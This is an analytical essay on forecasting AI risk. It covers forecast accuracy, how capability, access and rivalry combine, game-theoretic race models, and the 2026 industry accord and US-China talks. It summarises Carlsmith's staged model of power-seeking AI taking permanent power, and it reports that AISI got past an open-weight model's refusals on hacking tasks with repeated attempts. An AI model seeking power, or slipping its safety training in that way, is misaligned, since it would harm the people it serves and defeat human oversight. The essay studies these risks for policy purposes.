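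The same forecasters who were too cautious about some technologies were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Adjusting the forecasts for every driver in the same direction would therefore improve some and worsen others.

Short-range forecasts of AI have been better, with some bad misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. That miss matters because hacking skill made Kestrel dangerous. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the best system to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end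 of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved was practically uncorrelated with their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so the tournament gives no support for adopting the most accurate forecasters' view of the long-term risks.

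Kokotajlo and others wrote *AI 2027* as a dated story, so it provides a rare test of a forecast that covers several drivers. Lifland and colleagues graded it in August 2026 and found that AI had advanced at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. The chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was close to what happened, but the chapter on mid-2026 was not. In that chapter, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and gives high priority to acquiring computing power, and the graders see no sign that it has done so. The story's leading company has also secured itself against criminal groups and disloyal employees, a standard the graders think OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet meet. This is only one scenario, and its authors graded their own work, but it shows how little a good capability forecast can tell a planner about the other drivers.

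### The drivers that few people forecast

Forecasts of access and cooperation are scarce, and those that exist are often too vague to score. *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* collects essays by scholars at the American think tank Brookings, and its introduction reports no clear consensus. An essay may explain a relationship better than a number, but nobody can check it against events or combine it mathematically with other forecasts.

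One question that did have a numerical forecast was whether the United States would introduce new export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025), the crowd's probability fell from 55 per cent in May to 10 per cent three weeks before the deadline. Even a confident forecast would have been little help in predicting access in the sense used here, because a rule on chips alone would have counted as a yes without making any published model less available.

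The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* comes closer to what a planner needs because it covers links between events. Its researchers asked what would make global AI governance more coherent or more fragmented by 2035. More than 70 per cent of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make it more coherent, and 53 per cent thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. These answers give the direction of each effect but not its probability.

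Analysts sometimes make a rough judgement about a combination of outcomes when they choose their scenarios. CSET's *Future Indices*, an older exercise from a research centre at Georgetown University, combined tension between the United States and China with the health of the AI industry. Its analysts left out the future in which tension falls and the industry declines because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely, which is a judgement about joint probability, though nobody put a figure on it.

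### Three forecasts of 50 per cent

Suppose that all these problems went away and everyone accepted a forecast for each of three drivers. In this invented example, high capability, wide access and open rivalry each have a probability of 50 per cent. Severe harm has a probability of 40 per cent if all three coincide and 2 per cent in every other configuration. If q is the joint probability of all three, then

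P(severe harm) = 0.40q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.38q.

The three forecasts do not determine q:

| How the drivers are related | q | Probability of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| All three never coincide | 0 | 2% |
| Independent | 0.125 | 6.75% |
| Always coincide | 0.5 | 21% |

The upper limit holds because three things cannot all happen more often than any one of them does. At the lower limit, every future lacks at least one of the three dangerous conditions. For example, wide access might always bring so much scrutiny that rivals are forced to cooperate. For any three probabilities a, b and c, the limits are

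max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ q ≤ min(a, b, c).

The chance that at least one condition is missing is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c). Because q is 1 minus that chance, its lower limit is 1 minus this sum.

New information about single drivers may not narrow the range of possible probabilities for severe harm. If better evidence raised each forecast from 50 to 60 per cent, the probability of severe harm could lie between 2 and 24.8 per cent, a wider range than before. A forecast for a single driver is much more useful when it is extreme. If wide access had a probability of 5 per cent, the probability of severe harm could not exceed 3.9 per cent, however the drivers were related. A planner who can show that one driver necessary for severe harm is very unlikely does not need to know much about the others.

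Knowing how every pair of drivers is related would not be enough either. If one of four equally likely futures has all three dangerous conditions and each of the others has a different one of them, every condition has a probability of 50 per cent and every pair is independent. In that case q is 0.25 and the probability of severe harm is 11.5 per cent. If instead one future has none of the conditions and each of the others has a different pair, the single forecasts and the relations between pairs are the same, but q is zero and the probability of severe harm is 2 per cent. The check of pairs had the same problem when three states were compatible two at a time but not together.

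*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) builds on Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution consists of the separate distributions plus a function, called a copula, that describes how they depend on one another. A forecaster who supplies only the separate distributions leaves out the copula. Perrier's example is a delivery business where AI may forecast demand, pick goods in the warehouse and handle the last leg of delivery. Where data on AI failures are missing, Perrier borrows distributions from similar processes and corrects them as records come in. This is reasonable for warehouses, where older machines are a close comparison. A race between states to build advanced AI has no comparison as close, and data are scarcest on how the drivers depend on one another.

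### The average future

A planner who knew the right value of q could still go wrong by preparing for the average. If the three dangerous conditions always coincide, the overall probability of severe harm is 21 per cent, but the risk is 40 per cent in half of the possible futures and 2 per cent in the other half.

It is worse to average the drivers first and then estimate the harm, because the danger comes from a combination of conditions that averaging removes. The estimate will therefore be lower than the average harm across the possible futures. In the example, the rule gives a seemingly cautious central case of moderate capability, fairly wide access and moderate rivalry only a 2 per cent chance of severe harm, since the three dangerous conditions are not all present.

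This affects what people build. Suppose an emergency programme could cut the probability of severe harm from 40 to 10 per cent when all three conditions hold, but had no effect otherwise. It would lower the overall probability from 21 to 6 per cent if the conditions always occur together, and from 6.75 to 3 per cent if they are independent. Someone planning for the central case would see no use for the programme, because the three conditions do not all hold in that case.

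### Cross-impact balances

Experts who cannot give a joint probability may still be able to say in which direction one driver influences another, and roughly how strongly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's *Cross-Impact Balances* (2006) turns such judgements into a method. A panel scores how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of the others, often on a scale from −3 to +3. A configuration, which assigns one state to each driver, is self-consistent if no driver has an alternative state with a higher total score from the other drivers' states than its current one.

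The three drivers in this example are progress (fast or slow), access (narrow or wide) and relations between countries (rivalry or cooperation). The invented scores below show the push towards fast progress, narrow access and rivalry. Because each driver has only two possible outcomes, the push towards the other outcome is the same number with the opposite sign.

| State | Push towards fast progress | Push towards narrow access | Push towards rivalry |
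|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | −1 |
| Narrow access | +1 | – | 0 |
| Wide access | −1 | – | +1 |
| Rivalry | +2 | +1 | – |
| Cooperation | −1 | −1 | – |

We test a configuration by adding up the pushes on each driver. With fast progress, narrow access and rivalry, the push on progress is +1 from access and +2 from relations, which makes +3 in favour of fast progress. The push on access is +2 + 1 = +3 in favour of narrow access, and the push on relations is +1 + 0 = +1 in favour of rivalry. Each driver is therefore in the state that the other two together favour. If a total is zero, either state is allowed.

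| Configuration | Total on progress | Total on access | Total on relations | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, narrow, rivalry | +3 | +3 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast, narrow, cooperation | 0 | +1 | +1 | No |
| Fast, wide, rivalry | +1 | +3 | +2 | No |
| Fast, wide, cooperation | −2 | +1 | +2 | No |
| Slow, narrow, rivalry | +3 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Slow, narrow, cooperation | 0 | −2 | −1 | No |
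| Slow, wide, rivalry | +1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Slow, wide, cooperation | −2 | −2 | 0 | Yes |

Two of the eight configurations are internally consistent: a fast race between a few closed developers, and slow progress with open models and cooperating states. The second depends on two opposing effects on the states cancelling out, because slow progress calms them and wide access makes them nervous.

The method improves on the pairwise check in morphological analysis because it tests each configuration as a whole and records which factors influence which others. It also handles feedback, as when rivalry speeds up progress and progress feeds rivalry. But it produces a list of stable configurations. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that both methods return an end state and not a sequence of events, so a planner doesn't learn how the world would reach that state or what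 might happen first.

The result can also depend on a single judgement. Suppose a panel member argues that rivalry speeds up progress less than the others think, because rivals hide their discoveries from each other, and the panel lowers that score from +2 to +1. The combination of slow progress, wide access and rivalry then also becomes self-consistent, because the push on progress in that world falls from +1 to 0 and all three of its drivers are tied. No expert could confidently tell a score of 2 from a score of 1, yet that difference decides whether a planner considers this future. An honest panel would rerun the calculation with many slightly different scores and report which configurations remain self-consistent in most of the runs.

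Even when the scores are right, the method has two further limits. It adds pushes together, so rivalry always has the same effect on progress, whether access is narrow or wide. It also assigns no probability to a self-consistent configuration. The fast race may be much more likely than the slow and cooperative world, or much less likely.

### Links whose direction is in dispute

Real panels face a bigger problem than choosing between 1 and 2, because they often disagree about the sign. The UK's Government Office for Science published tables of how its six drivers influence one another along with its 2026 scenarios, and many of the entries contain their own counterargument:

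| Link | One direction | The other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and cooperation | Powerful systems set off an arms race | Powerful systems bring states together |
| Security and cooperation | Shared standards make AI more secure | Insecure AI drives states to agree on standards |
| Access and security | Users can strip safeguards from open models | Outsiders can examine and test open models more easily |
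| Technical constraints and access | High costs leave development to large companies | Constraints stall the leaders and let open developers catch up |

The claims in the first, third and fourth rows conflict over whether a link is positive or negative. Both claims in the second row can be true, but they predict different things. If cooperation produces security, the two should rise together, whereas if insecurity produces cooperation, states will cooperate most after security has worsened.

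A cross-impact balance is more sensitive to disagreement about a score's sign than about its size. In the example above, fast progress pushed states towards rivalry with a score of +1. If it frightens them into negotiating instead, the score becomes −1. With all other scores at their original values, the fast race is then no longer self-consistent, but fast progress with narrow access and cooperation is. The slow, cooperative world remains self-consistent. The panel's opinion on this one link therefore determines whether the analysis pairs fast progress with a race or with an agreement.

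The office was right to print both directions, since there is too little evidence to choose between them. But anyone building a model from these tables has to pick a sign or run the model both ways. Averaging +1 and −1 to zero would treat progress as having no effect on relations between states, which neither side believes.

### Multiplying the stages of a catastrophe

Some writers avoid the question of how drivers are related by breaking a disaster into stages. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he completed in 2021. He considers whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and gives each stage a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

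1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand their strategic situation (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
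5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. The outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith stressed that the figures were rough and subjective, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on all the earlier stages, but critics doubt that people can estimate them that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the habit of splitting an event into many steps, assigning each a moderate probability and arriving at a small product. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Carlsmith for this in a review and put the risk far higher than he did.

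Multiplying the average probabilities of several stages can understate the probability that all of them happen. Suppose an analyst thinks two pictures of AI are equally likely. Each of six stages has a probability of 90 per cent in the dark picture and 40 per cent in the mild one. The average for each stage is 65 per cent, and multiplying the six averages gives 7.5 per cent. But the probability that all six stages happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.4⁶, which is 27 per cent. Multiplying the averages treats the stages as independent, when they have a common cause in whichever picture is true. Once the first stage has happened, the dark picture is more likely, so the probability of the second rises to 75 per cent. After five stages have happened, the probability of the sixth is 89 per cent.

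Breaking a risk into stages also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5 per cent covers only catastrophes that pass through all six stages, so it excludes, for example, a war between two states that rely on AI. He did not offer it as an estimate of the total risk from AI.

Stages are still useful because people tend to find a detailed story more convincing than it deserves (the conjunction fallacy), and having to consider each step can correct that. A sceptic can also see exactly where to disagree. Reviewers who tried Carlsmith's stages reached totals from well below 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and readers can compare their answers to find which stages account for the difference.

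The lack of separate stages for access and cooperation is a problem for deployment policy, because their effects are hidden in the probabilities of the other stages. Systems are more likely to cause damage at stage 4 if many careless developers can deploy them, and people are more likely to contain the damage at stage 5 if states warn each other. Multiplying the stage probabilities could give the same total of 5 per cent whether the risk is 5 per cent in every configuration, or 1 per cent in a cooperative world and 9 per cent in an equally likely racing one. Only the second case would give a government a reason to spend money on cooperation.

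### Maps of causes

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to map the hidden connections. Its members, among them Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and David Manheim, published a summary report in 2022. They expanded an earlier diagram of the main hypotheses in AI safety debates into a large network, built in modelling software. An arrow from one question to another means that the answer to the first affects the answer to the second. The network runs from general views about intelligence, through the possible routes to human-level AI and the speed of progress afterwards, to whether safety research will succeed and how things might fail.

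A map like this can represent the common cause that the hypothetical analyst overlooked. Someone's view of how hard intelligence is to engineer affects both when they expect advanced AI to arrive and how quickly they expect it to improve afterwards. On the map, arrows run from the question of difficulty to the other two, so changing the answer to it changes both forecasts.

Arrows also reduce the number of judgements people have to make. The six UK drivers, with five states each, have 15,625 configurations, so a full joint distribution needs 15,624 separate probabilities (the last one follows from the rest). If each driver depends directly on at most two others, and there are no loops, 424 are enough. The saving comes entirely from leaving out arrows, and each omission is a claim that two drivers have no direct connection.

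The project's report was mainly a map of arguments. It left most of the collection of probabilities from experts for later, and covered the technical questions in much more detail than the behaviour of states or the effects of open models. A network without loops also handles feedback badly. To show rivalry speeding up progress and progress increasing rivalry, an analyst has to draw each driver once for every period, with rivalry in 2027 affecting progress in 2028 and so on, which again increases the number of judgements needed. A cross-impact balance handles loops easily but gives no probabilities.

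### Asking about the links

Researchers have begun to ask forecasters how outcomes would depend on the course of AI progress. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would happen to society under several hypothetical scenarios of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) followed with a much larger survey, in which many questions about harm specified a scenario of AI progress, so the researchers could estimate part of the extra risk from rapid progress. Both studies varied capability but not access or rivalry, so the answers average over each forecaster's assumptions about those two drivers.

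Most of the disagreement may be about the links between drivers. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts differ about AI's economic effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect different rates of progress. Nobody has shown that the same is true of severe harm, but if it is, a perfect forecast of capability would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

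Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic conditions, because officials can use the answers. AI systems could in principle produce thousands of these conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, and the experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

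Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose forecasters say that severe harm is more likely in futures where the great powers sign an AI treaty than in futures where they don't. They could be right even if treaties make everyone safer, because states might sign one mainly after a serious accident has shown how dangerous AI has become, as most respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey would expect. Because the futures being compared may differ in more than the treaty, the forecast doesn't show a government deciding whether to negotiate how a treaty would change its current situation.

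## How rivalry and cooperation change the effect of capability

A government needs to know how rivals behave without a treaty before it can judge what a treaty would change. Game theorists have built simple models of this behavior, in which every competitor can go faster by taking less care.

### The basic race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. (The paper calls this "capability", but it means a team's ability to build AI, not what its AI can do.) Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster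 for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At e = 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by dropping all its precautions. That rarely changes the winner if skills range up to 10, but it often does if they only range up to 1.

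In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The safety level at that point depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Equilibrium safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | s = μ / (en) |
| Only its own skill, x | s = x / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's skill | Winner's s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team |

The first formula comes from setting a team's gain from cutting safety equal to its loss. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain, seε/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). The second formula is derived the same way at each level of skill, and skilled teams take more care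 because they expect to win anyway.

The third formula depends on what the second team could do. To overtake a leader with safety s and a lead of Δ, it would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would then be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

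### Two labs

Suppose two invented labs, Alder and Birch, have skill levels of 1.2 and 0.9, μ is 1.5, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If neither lab knows either skill level, both choose a safety level of 0.75, so Alder wins with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If each knows only its own skill level, Alder chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40 per cent. If both know both skill levels, competition limits Alder to 0.3 and the risk is 70 per cent.

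At an enmity of 0.2, Alder takes full precautions in all three cases and the risk is zero. Skill is the same throughout, so rivalry alone determines whether it leads to disaster here.

Alder has a comfortable lead, and other pairs of labs would fare differently. Averaging over all possible skills gives these risks of disaster, still with μ at 1.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.2 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.2 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
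|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own | 21% | 50% | 31% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 13% | 52% | 28% | 75% |

In every column, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. A team that knows nothing about its chances is reluctant to skimp on safety, because a disaster would spoil a victory it might get anyway. Once teams know their own skill, the weak ones take more risks, though a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's skill is known, the leader skimps on safety whenever the second team is close, even if both are very good.

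Close rivals are much more common than fields in which everyone is weak, especially when skill matters a lot. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ increased to 3, the risk is 15 per cent if teams know only their own skill and 30 per cent if they know everyone's. At low enmity, full information can be safer, because even a small lead allows the leader to take full precautions. At an enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough.

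Adding teams usually raises the risk. When teams know either everyone's skill or no one's, including their own, another competitor always raises the risk, unless it starts at zero and stays there. When teams know only their own skill, adding teams can lower the risk, because the most skilled of several teams is seldom weak. At an enmity of 0.2 and μ of 3, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 5 to 1 per cent. At an enmity of 1, the same change raises it from 15 to 50 per cent.

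### What the results depend on

These percentages are not forecasts. They follow from several strong assumptions:

- The higher score wins for certain, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.
- Only the winner's precautions matter, and a disaster hurts everyone equally.
- There is one round, and no team can wait, drop out or make a deal.
- Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

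The example also shows why restraint by one lab has a different effect from a rule for all labs. Suppose enmity is 1, all skills are known, and only Alder takes full precautions. Birch can then win with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk of disaster falls from 70 to about 30 per cent, but Alder loses the race, which it considers as bad as a disaster. If both labs take full precautions, Alder still wins and there is no disaster.

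Getting Birch to agree to the rule is hard. At an enmity of 1, Birch values Alder's success no more than it values a disaster, so it gains nothing from the rule. At an enmity of 0.5, the rule raises Birch's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.5. An agreement is therefore hardest to reach with a bitter rival that expects to lose.

### Luck and decisiveness

Real races are partly a matter of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two states but replace the certain winner with a probability:

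P(state 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

Here k is a state's skill minus its safety, and m is *decisiveness*, which determines how much a small lead in k raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to help a state win. Decisiveness also determines whether states should reveal their skill. Openness lets a state that is far behind see that racing is pointless, but two states that discover they are close may abandon their precautions. In one simulated race with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

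Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, both states take less care, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but controls only part of the danger. At an enmity of 1, when neither state knows its own or its rival's skill and both contribute equally to the danger, they choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster (unless that level is already at its maximum).

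Their historical cases show how secrecy and openness can each go wrong. In the 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of a large missile force without proving it existed. The United States believed it was behind and built faster. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, pushed the Americans to speed up their own satellite programme. These cases don't test the mechanism, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

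In these models, AI capability acts mainly through enmity and decisiveness. States are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing would do them little harm. If AI could shift the balance of power, the same two states would have much more to lose. Decisiveness may also rise as the route to a technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily. More capable AI could therefore make a race more dangerous even if relations between the states did not change.

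### When help backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait for a technology to become safer, which the models discussed so far do not allow. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

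Making the powerful version safer can increase the total risk, because states that were holding back may decide to use it. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20 per cent, the leader holds back too, and if the other state catches up, both use the safer version. Research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to stop holding back.

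A close race can also be safer than an unequal one, contrary to what the earlier models suggest. A state that is behind may gamble on cruder technology that it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it has less reason to gamble. A state that is behind gambles only if enmity is high and the cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise it waits, and helping it catch up adds danger.

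*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a two-player race chose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove the choice. A simple game is weak evidence about governments, which have advisers and much more to lose, but the result suggests that the pressure on those who are behind isn't just a product of the mathematical models.

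The models support different advice in different circumstances:

| Action | Lowers risk when | Raises risk when |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing one's progress | The gap is wide, or luck largely decides the race | Rivals are close, enmity is high and small leads decide the race |
| Sharing safety research | The improvement is large, or states already deploy their most powerful systems | The improvement is modest and states are holding back |
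| Helping a laggard catch up | It is hostile and capable enough to gamble | It would otherwise wait or give up |

A policy of sharing all safety research would therefore sometimes do harm. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing until the safety improvement is large, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. They don't conclude that safety research is generally harmful. When enmity is high, states may already be using their most dangerous systems, and making those safer helps everyone.

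Secrecy also looks worse once rivals can make agreements, because each needs to know whether the other is keeping them. In another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. An independent inspector might help by checking compliance without showing each company how close its rivals are.

### Coordination between companies in 2026

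*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies reach the end of this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen in their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

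Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. Because these are inputs, the useful result is the comparison between policies. If one company slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, so the industry gets much less of the benefit than if a common rule bound every company. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, a far smaller reduction than the common rule achieves.

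In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of new models. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they supported him, while President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the concerns. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. These promises do not limit how fast either company develops new models.

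On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it isn't a law and sets no common auditor or testing method.

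The companies have since agreed to some dates. On 3 December they met the government's AI task force and promised to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can now check whether the companies keep these promises, but the accord still gives nobody the power to punish a company that breaks them.

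Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because each company gains as much as before from going faster. The accord's audits could still reduce risk if they lead companies to take more care. How much they help will depend on the standards, which the companies are setting for themselves.

The government also wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A government that believes this will be reluctant to accept a limit that might let a rival catch up.

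### Coordination between the United States and China

Cooperation between the two leading states has gone less far. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Neither measure limits what either country may build.

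An incident channel could still do some good. If one state learns from a rival's accident that a kind of system is more dangerous than it thought, it has a reason to wait, whereas a modest safety improvement can encourage it to deploy. But a state that fears looking weak may not report its worst accidents, and a rival might learn nothing from a vague report except how far that state's AI has advanced.

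Talks could also lower enmity, the only change that never increases risk in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a leader could share technology in exchange for a laggard staying out of the race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. An equivalent for AI would be harder to design, because the same model may be useful in both hospitals and weapons programmes.

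### If it hardly matters who builds it

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that beyond some level of capability, it hardly matters who wins the race to build advanced AI or how careful or well-meaning the winner is. Developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system acquires in training. A system much more capable than people could pursue the wrong goals effectively enough to kill everyone, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

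A small change to the race between Alder and Birch captures this view. Suppose a lab with safety level s succeeds with probability βs, so that even a lab taking every precaution succeeds only with probability β. All the payoffs shrink in proportion, so the labs make the same choices as before. In the original race, at an enmity of 1 and with all skills known, a rule requiring full precautions cut the risk from 70 per cent to zero. If β is 0.05, the same rule cuts the risk only from 98.5 to 95 per cent, so cooperation on precautions is almost worthless.

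Cooperation to avoid building such a system becomes much more valuable. In the basic model somebody always builds it, but a government that believed β was 0.05 would prefer that nobody did. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt. A halt would require stricter cooperation than a shared safety standard, because it fails if a single developer goes ahead, while a standard can reduce risk even if some developers ignore it.

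Rivalry makes it harder to halt AI development, even if it has no effect on what happens afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for making AI safe, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Officials might also accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. On that view, circumstances such as rivalry matter most before anyone builds the system.

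Nobody knows the value of β, or at what capability it would become very small. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is low for systems far beyond human ability, but their argument doesn't apply to weaker systems, where the builder's care and the users' motives still make a large difference. Someone who finds the argument plausible but uncertain has reason to want both common safety standards now and a way to stop later.

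The choice between slowing down and stopping depends largely on what researchers could learn in the extra time. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, which makes delay very valuable. If researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

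## How access to models changes the effect of capability

People other than the developer get access to a capability through a paid service, published model weights, theft or a cheaper imitation. How much damage it does then depends on who gets it and whether defenders had it first. The race models leave this out because they assume that a capability stays with whoever builds it.

### The parts of access

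Price limits how many times people can attempt a task with a model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of having different models attempt a simulated attack on a company network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models. Ten full-length attempts with Opus cost as much as about 700 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model gets less far each time.

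How people access a model determines whether its developer keeps control over its use. Someone using a closed model sends requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them, block some of them, ban the user or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads a model's parameters (also called its weights) can run it unmonitored. But not everyone can use a downloadable model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 2.8 trillion parameters, which is far too large for a home computer. The model's licence also requires some businesses that sell it as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, a condition that cloud providers will probably follow but criminals have no reason to.

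Monitoring, automatic filters and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its parameters, so the refusals remain when someone downloads it, but AISI says that users who download a model can often undo this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past these refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

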